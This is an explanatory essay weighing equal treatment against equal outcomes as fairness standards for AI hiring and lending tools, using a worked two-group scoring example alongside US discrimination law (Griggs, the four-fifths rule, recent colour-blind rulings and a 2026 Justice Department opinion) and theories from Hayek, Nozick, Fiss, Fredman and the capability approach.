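# Equal Treatment or Equal Outcomes: The Political Choice Behind Fairness Rules for AI

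## What equal treatment and equal outcomes mean for an automated decision

Equal treatment and equal outcomes are two standards for judging whether a decision is fair to different groups. Equal treatment, also known as formal equality, means judging everyone by the same rule, regardless of group. Equal outcomes means that groups receive favourable decisions at similar rates. For instance, an employer hires similar shares of men and women, or a bank grants mortgages to similar shares of Black and white applicants. Some people see similar rates as a goal, while others see a gap only as a sign that something may be wrong with the rule.

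Much of the concern with outcomes comes from a broader idea called substantive equality. Its supporters judge a rule by how it affects people in their actual, unequal circumstances, and they do not necessarily want identical results.

The disagreement is much older than computers, but artificial intelligence (AI) has given it many new cases. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, by Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that polices job discrimination, says that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act classes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as high-risk. Such software applies one rule to everybody. Where groups differ in recorded income, schooling or work history, that rule usually gives them different results,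 and people then disagree about whether anyone has been wronged.

### From records to a decision

A typical scoring system starts with records of past cases whose results the developer knows, such as borrowers who repaid or defaulted, or employees who did well or left within a year. A statistical program searches those records for combinations of inputs that went along with good results, and produces a formula from them. The user then enters a new applicant's record and gets a score, which estimates how likely a good result is for that person.

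A score leads to a decision only once somebody chooses a cut-off, usually based on how many places there are or how much risk the organisation will accept. Applicants who score above the cut-off get the job interview or the loan, and those below it do not. People therefore have to decide at least two things themselves: what the system should predict and where to set the cut-off.

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Its base rate is the share for whom the predicted event, such as repaying a loan, happens. The decision-maker can change the selection rate by moving the cut-off, but the base rate depends on the applicants, or at least on the records kept about them.

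Lawyers are concerned with groups defined by a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, religion or disability on which the law restricts discrimination. Deleting that trait from the records does not remove all trace of it, because other inputs, called proxies, can carry information about it. A postcode can carry a good deal of information about race, and a gap in employment can carry some about sex.

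### Two groups and one score

Suppose that two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants, and that a system sorts them into three bands.

| Score band | Chance of success, either group | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 500 | 200 |
| Middle | 50% | 300 | 300 |
| Low | 20% | 200 | 500 |

A given score means the same chance of success in both groups, a property called calibration. But the base rates differ. If every applicant got a place, an average of 590 people in A and 410 in B would succeed. The example leaves open whether this difference comes from schooling, inherited wealth, earlier discrimination or something else that affects an applicant's record. People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about what obligations that history creates.

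If there are 700 places, a decision-maker who wants as many successes as possible sets the cut-off at a high score and selects the 700 people who reached it, 500 from A and 200 from B. Each has an 80 per cent chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 560, and no other way of filling the places yields more. The selection rates are 50 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, so it would take 350 people from each. In A, all 350 can come from the high band, for 280 expected successes. B has only 200 high scorers, so its other 150 places go to the middle band, for 160 plus 75, or 235, expected successes. The total is 515. The 45 missing successes result from giving 150 places to people with a 50 per cent chance of success instead of people with an 80 per cent chance.

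The totals don't show who gains and who loses. Under parity, B's expected successes rise from 160 to 235, while A's fall from 400 to 280. B's expected failures also rise, from 40 to 115. This increase hardly matters if a failure is a training course left unfinished without harm to the trainee, but it matters a good deal if a failure is a loan default that affects the borrower for years.

With 1,000 places, all 700 high scorers get in, and 300 places remain for the 600 people in the middle band. Half of those 600 come from each group, and each person has a 50% chance of success. A lottery among them would give each group 150 places on average, for totals of 650 for A and 350 for B. The decision-maker could instead give all 300 places to B, for totals of 500 each. The expected number of successes is 710 either way.

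| Places | Rule | Taken from A | Taken from B | B's selection rate as a share of A's | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | One cut-off at the high band | 500 | 200 | 40% | 560 |
| 700 | Equal selection rates | 350 | 350 | 100% | 515 |
| 1,000 | High band, then a lottery in the middle band | 650 | 350 | 54% | 710 |
| 1,000 | High band, then the middle band of B only | 500 | 500 | 100% | 710 |

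Both 1,000-place rules are equally efficient, so the choice between them is purely one of principle. A defender of equal treatment will want the lottery, because it gives every middle-band applicant the same chance. Under the other rule, every middle-band applicant from B gets a place and none from A does, though they differ only in group membership. Someone who cares about outcomes will answer that the lottery again gives B a lower selection rate, 35 per cent against 65 for A, and that in this case the gap could be closed without reducing expected successes.

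All of this assumes an accurate score. A large part of the real quarrel is over whether the records deserve that much trust.

### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

American lawyers have argued over the same choice for more than fifty years, usually starting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The case arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII plainly forbids disparate treatment (direct discrimination in Europe), which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Griggs* raised the question of what lawyers later called disparate impact (indirect discrimination in Europe), which means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. Some laws forbid such harm unless the user of the rule can justify it.

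Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. According to the text of the opinion on FindLaw, the company openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department until Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965. The best-paid jobs there paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four operating departments. Since 1955 the company had required a high-school diploma from people hired directly into the better departments. When it dropped its policy of confining Black workers to Labor in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out. On the day the Act took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new recruits to the better departments. From September, existing staff without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. The company set the pass marks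 near the national median for high-school graduates, so roughly half of all graduates would have failed.

Thirteen of the 14 Black employees took the case to the Supreme Court. The Court of Appeals had upheld the requirements because it found no racial purpose behind them and found that the company applied them fairly to white and Black workers. This reasoning rests almost purely on equal treatment. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, with one justice not taking part.

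The evidence included 1960 census figures showing that 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke used. These figures don't cover Duke's own applicants, but nobody disputed that white workers did far better on the requirements. The Court attributed the difference to the inferior schooling that Black North Carolinians had received under segregation.

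The other evidence concerned whether a diploma or a test score predicted job performance, which nobody at Duke had seriously studied. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve the quality of its workforce. Yet white employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotion. Over about sixteen months in 1965 and 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of the white workforce as a whole.

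On that evidence, the Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". It accepted that the company might have meant well, since Duke was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, but held that good intent did not make the requirements lawful. Under the Court's test of business necessity, a practice that shuts out Black workers is unlawful unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance.

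Chief Justice Burger's opinion did not require equal outcomes, however. He wrote that Congress had not guaranteed anybody a job regardless of qualifications, and that it had forbidden discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority". Employers had to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". Burrows applies the same reasoning to software. She would ask of any screening device, including a machine that scores CVs, whether it measures what the job requires.

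Duke's tests were easy to object to in one respect, because no one had shown that they predicted job performance. The score in the two-group example does predict success and means the same thing in both groups, yet it selects members of A at two and a half times the rate of members of B. Someone can fully agree with *Griggs* and still be undecided about whether that difference is acceptable.

### The three steps of proof and the four-fifths rule

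In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court made disparate-impact cases easier for employers to defend. It held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that an employer had only to produce evidence of a business justification, and that the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress responded in 1991 by adding rules to Title VII on what each side must prove and in what order.

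The worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

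Normally the worker has to identify the specific practice that causes the harm. But if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the process as one practice. Congress wrote that exception long before employers could buy machine-learned scores, but a score that blends hundreds of inputs seems to fit it.

The same 1991 act made it unlawful to adjust employment test results, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under an older clause of Title VII, no employer has to prefer anyone merely to correct a numerical imbalance in the workforce. So Congress made employers answerable for unjustified gaps and, in the same act, banned the most direct way of closing them.

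The statute does not specify how large a gap must be, so enforcement agencies have used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that goes back to a panel of 32 professionals in California in the early 1970s. Federal agencies included it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. Under the rule, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and courts have questioned the 80 per cent line as arbitrary since the 1980s. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing adverse impact law might apply to selection tools that use AI, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026)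 now holds the EEOC's rules on validating such tools unlawful.

In *Griggs* the test figures, 6 per cent against 58, would have given a ratio of about 10 per cent. In the two-group example with 700 places, B's rate of 20 per cent is 40 per cent of A's rate of 50, half of what the rule requires. With 1,000 places and a lottery, the ratio is 54 per cent. Even with 1,300 places, enough for everyone in the top two bands, it would be only 62.5 per cent. Across these three versions of the example, the ratio changes with the number of places while the applicants and their scores stay the same, so it is a crude way to judge the score itself.

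The four-fifths test is also less strict than demographic parity. Filling 700 places with 388 people from A and 312 from B would pass the test, with about 526 expected successes.

An employer with a low ratio must justify the practice, and may have a good justification. If the places in the example are jobs, the groups are racial groups and "success" means doing the job well, the employer can show at the second step that the score predicts performance, which Duke never could. B's rejected applicants would then need an alternative. Giving B the whole middle band when there are 1,000 places would lose no successes, but it amounts to a lower cut-off for B, which the 1991 act forbids. The applicants would have to propose something that applies to everyone, perhaps a different test, or a score built from other inputs that predicts about as well and leaves a smaller gap.

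### Several demands under one name

People who speak of equal outcomes generally want something more limited than identical results, and they do not all want the same thing. Few people defend identical results for their own sake. Hardly anyone, for example, would want a hospital to choose its surgeons by lottery so that every group was selected at the same rate.

A regulator may treat the 50 and 20 per cent selection rates only as a warning, investigate the score, and accept the result with 560 successes if the score is sound. A campaigner might want the developer to search for a less discriminatory alternative before using any score. Another person might accept the 500 and 500 split, because a tie between equally promising applicants may as well go to the group that is behind, but reject the 350 and 350 split because it turns away stronger candidates. A supporter of demographic parity would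 accept the 350 and 350 split too, along with the loss of 45 successes, perhaps to repair a past wrong or because they doubt that the records show what B's applicants can do. Others want equal true-positive rates instead, so that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in each group, or focus on the position of whoever is worst off.

Equal treatment also has more than one meaning. Some of its defenders may accept any input, including a postcode, as long as the same formula applies to everyone. Others may see the postcode as a proxy for group membership. Legal definitions differ on intent. In American law, a disparate-treatment claim depends on the employer's motive, though a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. Meding notes that direct discrimination in EU law requires no intent.

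Computer scientists have turned many of these demands into fairness metrics, numbers that compare a system's results for different people or groups. Some of these metrics are mathematically incompatible. For example, calibration generally conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. Meding warns that this can lead to "fairness hacking," in which a user picks whichever metric makes the system look fair and reports that one.

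## The case for equal treatment

Supporters of equal treatment judge a system by the rule it applies, so they do not need to choose among fairness metrics. If the rule serves a legitimate purpose and applies equally to everyone, they do not consider a gap between groups wrong in itself. Many would welcome smaller gaps, but they object to closing them by treating people differently because of their group.

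### Philosophical roots

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that quarrels over fairness arise when equals get unequal shares, or when people who are not equal get equal ones. Philosophers usually shorten this to "treat like cases alike". The maxim is of little use until someone decides which similarities matter, and Aristotle decided by asking what the thing being distributed is for. In the *Politics*, he argued that flutes should go to the best players, not the best-born. For a job, the similarity that matters is ability to do the work. Middle-band applicants from A and B are alike by that test, which is why the two-group example uses a lottery.

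In *Equality, Value, and Merit*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek based his case for equal treatment on the differences between people. He thought it a mistake to defend equal treatment of minorities by claiming that they do not differ from other people, because this implies that a real difference would justify unequal treatment. He argued that the law should treat people equally even though they differ. Because they differ, equal treatment will leave them in unequal positions, and a government that wants to equalise their positions has to treat them unequally. Equality before the law therefore conflicts with what Hayek called material equality, and he held that a free society must choose equality before the law.

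Hayek did not claim that successful people deserve their success. He thought that a good mind or a fine voice is largely luck, as are kind or wealthy parents, and that others pay for what a person's work is worth to them, which has little to do with moral merit. Showing that A's higher scores come from unearned advantages therefore does not refute his position. He also allowed that a government with several ways of doing a legitimate job may well prefer the one that happens to reduce inequality, which is quite close to the idea of a less discriminatory alternative.

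Hayek held that nobody can conclusively determine what another person is capable of, and he admired the older liberal ideal that everyone should be allowed to try. This makes him awkward to cite in defence of scoring software, because an employer who rejects everyone below a cut-off score relies on an estimate of what applicants can do. Rejected applicants can try elsewhere, but this helps them less if most employers buy the same software.

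In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked "patterned" principles, which require people's shares to match something about them, such as need or merit. He asked readers to start from whatever distribution they thought just, then imagine that a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, which breaks the pattern, although every fan paid willingly. A government that wanted to preserve the pattern would have to keep forbidding such payments or taking back the proceeds. Nozick concluded that the justice of a distribution depends on how people came by their shares. Demographic parity resembles one of his patterns, because an auditor can check it from the selection rates without knowing how the employer chose anyone.

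Both men wrote mainly about what a government may force people to do. A private employer who freely decides to hire equal shares of two groups coerces nobody, so neither argument is enough to condemn that decision. Condemning it also requires the claim that the right to fair treatment belongs to individuals and not to groups.

Under demographic parity with 700 places, 150 high-band applicants from A lose out to middle-band applicants from B. The admission of 350 other members of A does not compensate those 150, who may have done nothing to harm anyone in B. The benefit also may not reach the people who most need it, since an applicant from a comfortable home in B may take the place of one from a poor home in A.

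### The colour-blind Constitution

American judges have developed the individual-rights claim further than anyone else. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use race no more than that interest requires.

The school admissions rule in the Supreme Court case *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007) would be easy to program. Seattle let children entering high school rank the schools they wanted. If too many chose the same one, the district first admitted those with a brother or sister there, and then it considered race. About 41 per cent of the district's pupils were white. If a school's racial mix differed from the district's by more than ten percentage points,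 the district gave priority to pupils whose race would bring it closer. It considered distance from home only after that. The rule resembles giving the whole middle band to B in the 1,000-place example, because race decided between children whose claims were equal up to that point.

The Court struck down this plan and a similar one in Jefferson County, Kentucky, by five votes to four. Seattle's tiebreaker had affected about 307 assignments in one year, and the district could identify only 52 pupils whom the tiebreaker had sent to a school they had not asked for. The majority took these small numbers as a sign that the district could have managed without using race. Chief Justice Roberts went further in a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined. He wrote that the way to end racial discrimination "is to stop discriminating on the basis of race". He also repeated an earlier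 holding that equal protection "protects persons, not groups", and argued that racial balancing has no stopping point because the target changes whenever the population does.

Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote but thought this too rigid. He would have let school authorities consider race in general ways, such as when deciding where to build a school or how to draw attendance zones, as long as they did not sort individual children by race.

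By 2023 Roberts no longer needed a vote like Kennedy's. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Court effectively ended race-based admissions at American colleges. Justice Thomas argued in a separate opinion that even laws meant to correct historical discrimination may not take race into account, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend ‘Colorblind Constitution’ Embrace* (2026).

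The Court applied this reasoning to electoral maps in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026. Louisiana had drawn a congressional map with one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge held that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bars voting practices that result in members of a racial group having less opportunity than others to elect their candidates. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters sued. Six justices held that section 2 had never required the second district, so the state had sorted voters by race without a good enough reason.

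Justice Alito's majority opinion plainly describes equal treatment by an algorithm. Because mapmakers now generally use computers, he asked readers to think of a state's criteria as the parameters of a program. These might include compact districts, few split counties, safe seats for incumbents, or an advantage for one party. The program assigns every voter to a district, and that assignment determines the voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate. Alito wrote that a minority voter can claim that chance, "nothing less and nothing more".

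Alito counted partisan advantage as a race-neutral criterion, even in states where Black and white voters mostly support different parties. A state may therefore use a criterion that closely tracks race, as long as it did not choose the criterion for that reason. By the same reasoning, an employer could use a postcode in a hiring score. Critics object, for example in Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang*, that the Court has undone Congress's 1982 amendment to section 2, which extended the section to discriminatory results as well as purposes.

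The Supreme Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution" in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), an unsigned order of 2 June that let Alabama use a disputed congressional map. The phrase goes back to Justice Harlan's 1896 dissent from *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which upheld racial segregation. Two law professors gave Bloomberg Government opposite readings of the order. Josh Blackman said the government must now disregard colour even when it says it is helping minorities. Nikolas Bowie replied, in effect, that Harlan was protesting obvious discrimination, whereas the Court was using his words to leave in place a map that a lower court had found intentionally discriminatory.

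### The argument against liability for effects

These cases restrain governments, but most employers are private. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) that the same principle limits what Title VII can require of employers.

Supporters of equal treatment first argued that an employer who is liable for gaps between groups risks a lawsuit over almost any job requirement, because nearly every requirement puts some protected group at a disadvantage. Defending a requirement costs money, so the employer may find it cheaper to watch the racial totals and make decisions that keep them even. One city, for example, threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it.

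The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office of Legal Counsel holds that the government may not compel or encourage others to do so either. If liability for unequal effects pushes employers to make decisions based on race, the government is discriminating through them. In the Office's view, even a change that never mentions race is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

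The Office avoided concluding that Congress's disparate-impact provisions are void by relying on the old idea that unequal results can be evidence of a motive. Under this reading, a gap in results may help to "smoke out" an employer who probably meant to discriminate, but the employer is not liable if the gap does not support a strong inference of intent. The Court had just read section 2 of the Voting Rights Act the same way in *Callais*.

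*Griggs* is the obvious difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled for the workers although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, given Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its new tests. Those facts make the Office's reading historically plausible, but it is harder to reconcile with the Court's statement that Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

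The Office also gives too little evidence for its claim about incentives. It cites court cases but no figures on how often employers respond to the law by hiring to balance group numbers. Some employers presumably respond by dropping requirements that do not predict performance, as the Court in *Griggs* wanted.

### The three limits and a screening tool

The Office sets three limits on disparate-impact claims. It does not discuss AI, but the limits would apply to a screening tool as they do to any other selection procedure. Suppose an employer buys software that scores CVs and, as in the 700-place example, selects 50 per cent of applicants from racial group A and 20 per cent from racial group B.

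Under the limit on business necessity, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, although Duke Power lost its case partly over a graduation requirement. Only a practice with no plausible connection to the job would fail. The employer would not need the kind of validation study described in the EEOC's guidelines, which list up to 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study.

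The CV software would pass easily because its scores predict success, but much worse software might pass too. Any trained score rests on correlations in past records, so a vendor can nearly always point to one. It is unclear whether a correlation alone would be enough, such as one between the typeface of a CV and later performance.

The applicants must next show that a particular practice of the employer, and not something outside its control, caused the gap. In one sense this is easy, because the score and the cut-off together produced the 50 and 20 per cent. But the employer will answer that the score only recorded a difference in base rates, 59 per cent against 41, which schools or earlier employers had created. If that answer succeeds, it is hard to see how the workers in *Griggs* could have won, since the Court traced their lower pass rates to segregated schooling. The applicants may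 also be unable to say which of several hundred inputs caused the gap. Congress made an exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated, but the Office does not mention it.

Finally, the applicants must identify a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer just as well, including on cost. Under the statute, workers can win without one if the employer fails to justify the practice, but the Office requires one for any liability.

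Suppose the applicants' expert builds a different score that selects 450 people from A and 250 from B, with 555 expected successes instead of 560. The employer can refuse it because it predicts slightly fewer successes. Even if the expert predicts 560, the employer can refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the figure, since the Office treats a debatable difference as too weak a sign of intent. The applicants win this point only if the employer turns down an improvement that plainly sacrifices no expected successes. In *Callais* the Court noted that experts can now generate millions of alternative maps, and a developer can likewise train many versions of a score. But rejected applicants start without the employer's records, whereas mapmakers work largely from public data.

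The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reminds employers in *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Private plaintiffs and states can still sue.

### What supporters want from a system

A builder who accepts the case for equal treatment leaves race, sex and other protected characteristics out of the inputs and uses one formula and one cut-off for everyone. The builder does not adjust the training, the scores or the cut-off to reach a target for any group, and breaks ties by lottery or by a criterion unrelated to group membership. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group that hopes the Justice Department's position will bring about "a true meritocracy" of this sort.

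Proxies such as postcodes are harder to judge. Under the reasoning in *Callais*, the answer depends on why the developer included the postcode. A developer who uses it because it predicts who will stay in the job, perhaps because people with short commutes stay longer, has done nothing wrong, but one who uses it to keep out people from Black neighbourhoods is discriminating by race. A stricter supporter of equal treatment might also remove a postcode that predicts well only because it stands in for race.

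Equal treatment still allows an employer to measure results by group. Kennedy approved of tracking pupils' enrolment and performance by race, and the Office accepts statistics as evidence of intent. An employer can keep race out of the score and store it in a separate file for audits. Dubravka Tosic, who analyses employment data for companies facing discrimination claims, says they can't manage what they don't measure, and advises them to keep collecting data on race despite the new opinion.

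It is less clear what the employer should do when an audit finds a gap and an equally accurate score with a smaller gap is available. Switching to that score because of the gap is acting to alter the racial balance, which the Office calls intentional discrimination. But refusing to switch gives applicants the strongest evidence of intent that the Office recognises, and the Office does not say how an employer can avoid both problems. Kennedy's reasoning would seem to permit the switch, since the new score still applies to everyone alike, and so would Hayek's preference for the more equal of two legitimate methods.

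### Past injustice under a blind rule

A rule can ignore race and still pass on the effects of racism. Justice Brennan made this objection in 1978, warning that the ideal of colour-blind law must not "become myopia which masks the reality". The diploma requirement in *Griggs* is a clear example, and a scoring model trained on similar records could do the same without anyone intending it.

Supporters of equal treatment can accept all of this but disagree about who should repair the damage and for whom. In *Callais* the Court accepted that a government may use race to remedy specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination, but not the effects of "societal discrimination." In *Parents Involved* Roberts had dismissed societal discrimination as too vague to justify a racial remedy. Nozick's theory includes a principle of rectification for past injustice, and he conceded that serious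 injustices might temporarily justify a more extensive state.

In practice, better schools, or training open to anyone with a poor education, would help the people who lost out, including the poor members of A. A lower cut-off for B would also help some of them, but it would increase the number who fail, as in the 700-place example.

This reply works well against demographic parity as a permanent goal, but it helps less with someone applying for a job now. A remedy for identified wrongs suits a case like Duke Power, where the company itself had kept Black workers in the worst jobs. It does little for an applicant held back by a bad school, a discriminatory landlord and a cautious bank, because a court could not hold any one of them responsible for the whole result. Anyone who relies on the reply has to accept that many such losses will go unremedied. The reply also assumes that the records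 are accurate. If they understate what B's applicants can do, using one formula for everyone does not treat like cases alike, and supporters of equal treatment have their own reason to object.

### Intent in a trained model

If liability depends on intent, that intent is hard to locate in a trained model. Perhaps neither the developer nor the employer wanted B to have a lower selection rate, and the developer may not know which inputs lowered it.

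A supporter can reply that the law has always been concerned with the people behind a system, who leave evidence in the tests they ran, the warnings they received and the fixes they refused. Alito imagined a state that rejects, without a legitimate reason, all of the many maps with majority-minority districts that its own program produces. A court could then infer a racial motive without deciding what the legislature was thinking. An employer would be in much the same position if it turned down several equally accurate scores and picked the one with the widest gap between groups.

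That answer works only if someone has produced the alternatives. An employer who never asked for any can't have rejected one, so the test gives employers an incentive not to look for them.

The Alabama litigation also suggests how hard it may be to prove intent. A three-judge court found intentional discrimination after an eleven-day trial with 51 witnesses and almost 800 exhibits, and later reaffirmed its finding. The Supreme Court nevertheless held, at a preliminary stage, that the state would probably win, partly because the judges had not presumed that the legislature acted in good faith. Private employers are not entitled to that presumption, but rejected applicants will usually know far less about how a vendor built its software than challengers know about a legislature, which debates in public.

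Some supporters will accept this result because they think a gap nobody intended is not discrimination. But the test also excuses an employer who could have avoided the gap without any loss and never checked, which looks more like negligence than bad luck. A legislature could address this by requiring employers to search for equally good alternatives, without requiring any particular result. The Office would probably resist even that, since it objects that the EEOC's guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice.

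## The case for equal outcomes

Supporters of equal outcomes begin with what happened to the applicants, so they do not have to find an intention in a trained model. If 50 per cent of applicants from group A and 20 per cent from group B get places, supporters want the gap explained, whatever the developer intended. They also consider how schools, landlords and earlier employers affected the applicants' records.

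### A goal, a warning sign and a social hierarchy

Some supporters want equal results as a goal. They believe that ability is spread roughly evenly across groups, so a fair society would give each group about its share of good jobs and loans, and they see no reason to wait for such a society. Demographic parity turns this goal into a rule that an employer can apply without trusting the records. But an employer can also meet the rule by choosing group B's applicants carelessly, or by levelling down, which means making group A worse off without helping group B.

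A more modest position treats unequal results as a sign that there may be an unjustified barrier. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition of civil rights groups, gives the example of Mary Louis, a Black woman who had paid her rent on time for 16 years. A landlord turned her down because of a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. Louis had a housing voucher, under which the housing authority pays about 73 per cent of the rent on average, but the score did not properly count it. Black and Hispanic people make up a disproportionate share of voucher holders, so this mistake about who could pay produced a racial gap. SafeRent settled the case for almost $2.3 million. A supporter of equal treatment could also object to the score, since it misjudged the applicants. If the score had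 been sound, investigating the gap would not have revealed an unjustified barrier.

The most ambitious position holds that a gap is wrong when it helps keep a group at the bottom of society, even if the score is accurate. Its supporters would not mind different hiring rates for people from two prosperous suburbs. But they might not be satisfied with equal hiring rates for Black and white applicants if the Black recruits all got the worst jobs.

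### Fiss and the standing of groups

The American law professor Owen Fiss put the argument about hierarchy into legal form in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976). His group-disadvantaging principle would forbid a state law or practice that aggravates or perpetuates "the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group" (quoted in Driver 2024, *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*). A judge would ask whether the group is in such a position and whether the practice worsens or prolongs it, but would not need to ask what the officials intended or whether they had sorted anyone by race.

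Scholars now call this the anti-subordination reading of equal protection, in contrast to the anticlassification reading, which bars the government from classifying people by race at all. Both readings condemn segregated schools, which sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior. They conflict over affirmative action, which classifies people by race but, according to most anti-subordination scholars, subordinates nobody. Driver notes that Fiss wrote partly to protect those programmes, then quite new, from judges who might strike them down. The Supreme Court took the opposite view that same year, holding in *Washington v. Davis* that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution.

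Fiss (2018), in *The Accumulation of Disadvantages*, argues that an institution should answer for harm that began elsewhere. In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court stopped a county from using a literacy test for voters because Black residents had received inferior schooling. The Court did so even though the voting officials did not run the schools and some of the voters had grown up in other counties or states. Two years later, *Gaston County* was the only precedent Chief Justice Burger cited in *Griggs*. Fiss finds in both cases a principle he calls cumulative responsibility, under which no institution may worsen, prolong or merely carry over a disadvantage that Black people received elsewhere. He thinks the real wrong is keeping the group in a lasting position of inferiority, and that discrimination is only one way of doing so.

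Fiss imagines the head of a firm asking "Why me?" He answers that the firm is responsible for its choice of test, and that everyone in a society, including a new firm, shares the duty to end that society's caste structure. This also answers an employer who says that the score merely recorded what the schools had done.

The theory is ambitious, but it places fairly light demands on the firm. The firm must pay for job-related tests and adopt a less discriminatory alternative where one exists, even if that costs somewhat more to run. It never has to hire people who cannot do the job adequately. In the two-group example with 700 places, the firm would have to look hard for a better score, but it would not have to take 350 people from each group.

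### Four dimensions and capabilities

Fiss says a good deal about what equality must remove and less about what it consists of. Sandra Fredman, a law professor at Oxford, has tried to fill that in. According to the University of Oxford's *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law*, Fredman first outlined a framework in 2002, in a paper for Britain's Equal Opportunities Commission. It now has four dimensions:

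- Redistribution redresses disadvantage.
- Recognition deals with stereotyping, stigma and violence.
- Participation gives a voice to people who usually lack one.
- Transformation accommodates differences between people and changes the structures that penalise them.

In *Substantive equality revisited*, Fredman (2016) argues against reducing substantive equality to a single formula, such as dignity. Albertyn and Fredman had already criticized South African courts for this in *Equality beyond dignity*.

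The four dimensions can conflict. A case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research, describes a benefit that gives disabled people money but may put them through humiliating assessments and ignore their views. Fredman would redesign it to serve all four as far as possible. The same criticism applies to a hiring system. Suppose group B consists of disabled applicants and the employer fills half its places from B. That redistributes jobs, but the applicants may still have had to reveal a diagnosis to a chatbot, and the work may still suit only people without a disability. Fredman's framework is good at exposing such problems but is less help to a builder who can fix only one of them.

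The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum focus on people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Equal resources may not give people equal capabilities. A wheelchair user with the same income as a neighbour cannot take the same job if the only bus there has steps. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, such as bodily health, that everyone should have to at least a minimum level, while Sen prefers to leave the list to public debate.

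*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) applies the capability approach to AI. An identical interface does not give everyone the same access, because disability, language, poverty and caring duties affect what a person can do with it. Ahn therefore recommends explanations in several languages, human advisers and cheaper appeals, though the paper is conceptual and does not test whether they work. Because capabilities belong to individuals, a system could be unfair under this approach even if it selected every group at the same rate, and a gap between groups might be acceptable if everyone had good alternatives.

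### Gaps that nobody intended

Fiss wrote about tests that a manager chose. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender who trains a model to predict defaults without using race as an input. The model finds that people who shop at certain stores, use certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. Those inputs predict defaults partly because segregation, inherited wealth and access to ordinary credit differ by race. The model predicts defaults as the lender intended, but Black applicants get fewer loans. A court will find no racial motive and no use of racial categories.

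Banks and colleagues add that better prediction may widen such gaps. In the civil rights era, removing a barrier often improved both fairness and accuracy, as when an employer dropped a diploma requirement that didn't predict job performance. But a powerful model can pick up on inequalities that do affect who repays a loan, and more accurate predictions can then make outcomes less equal.

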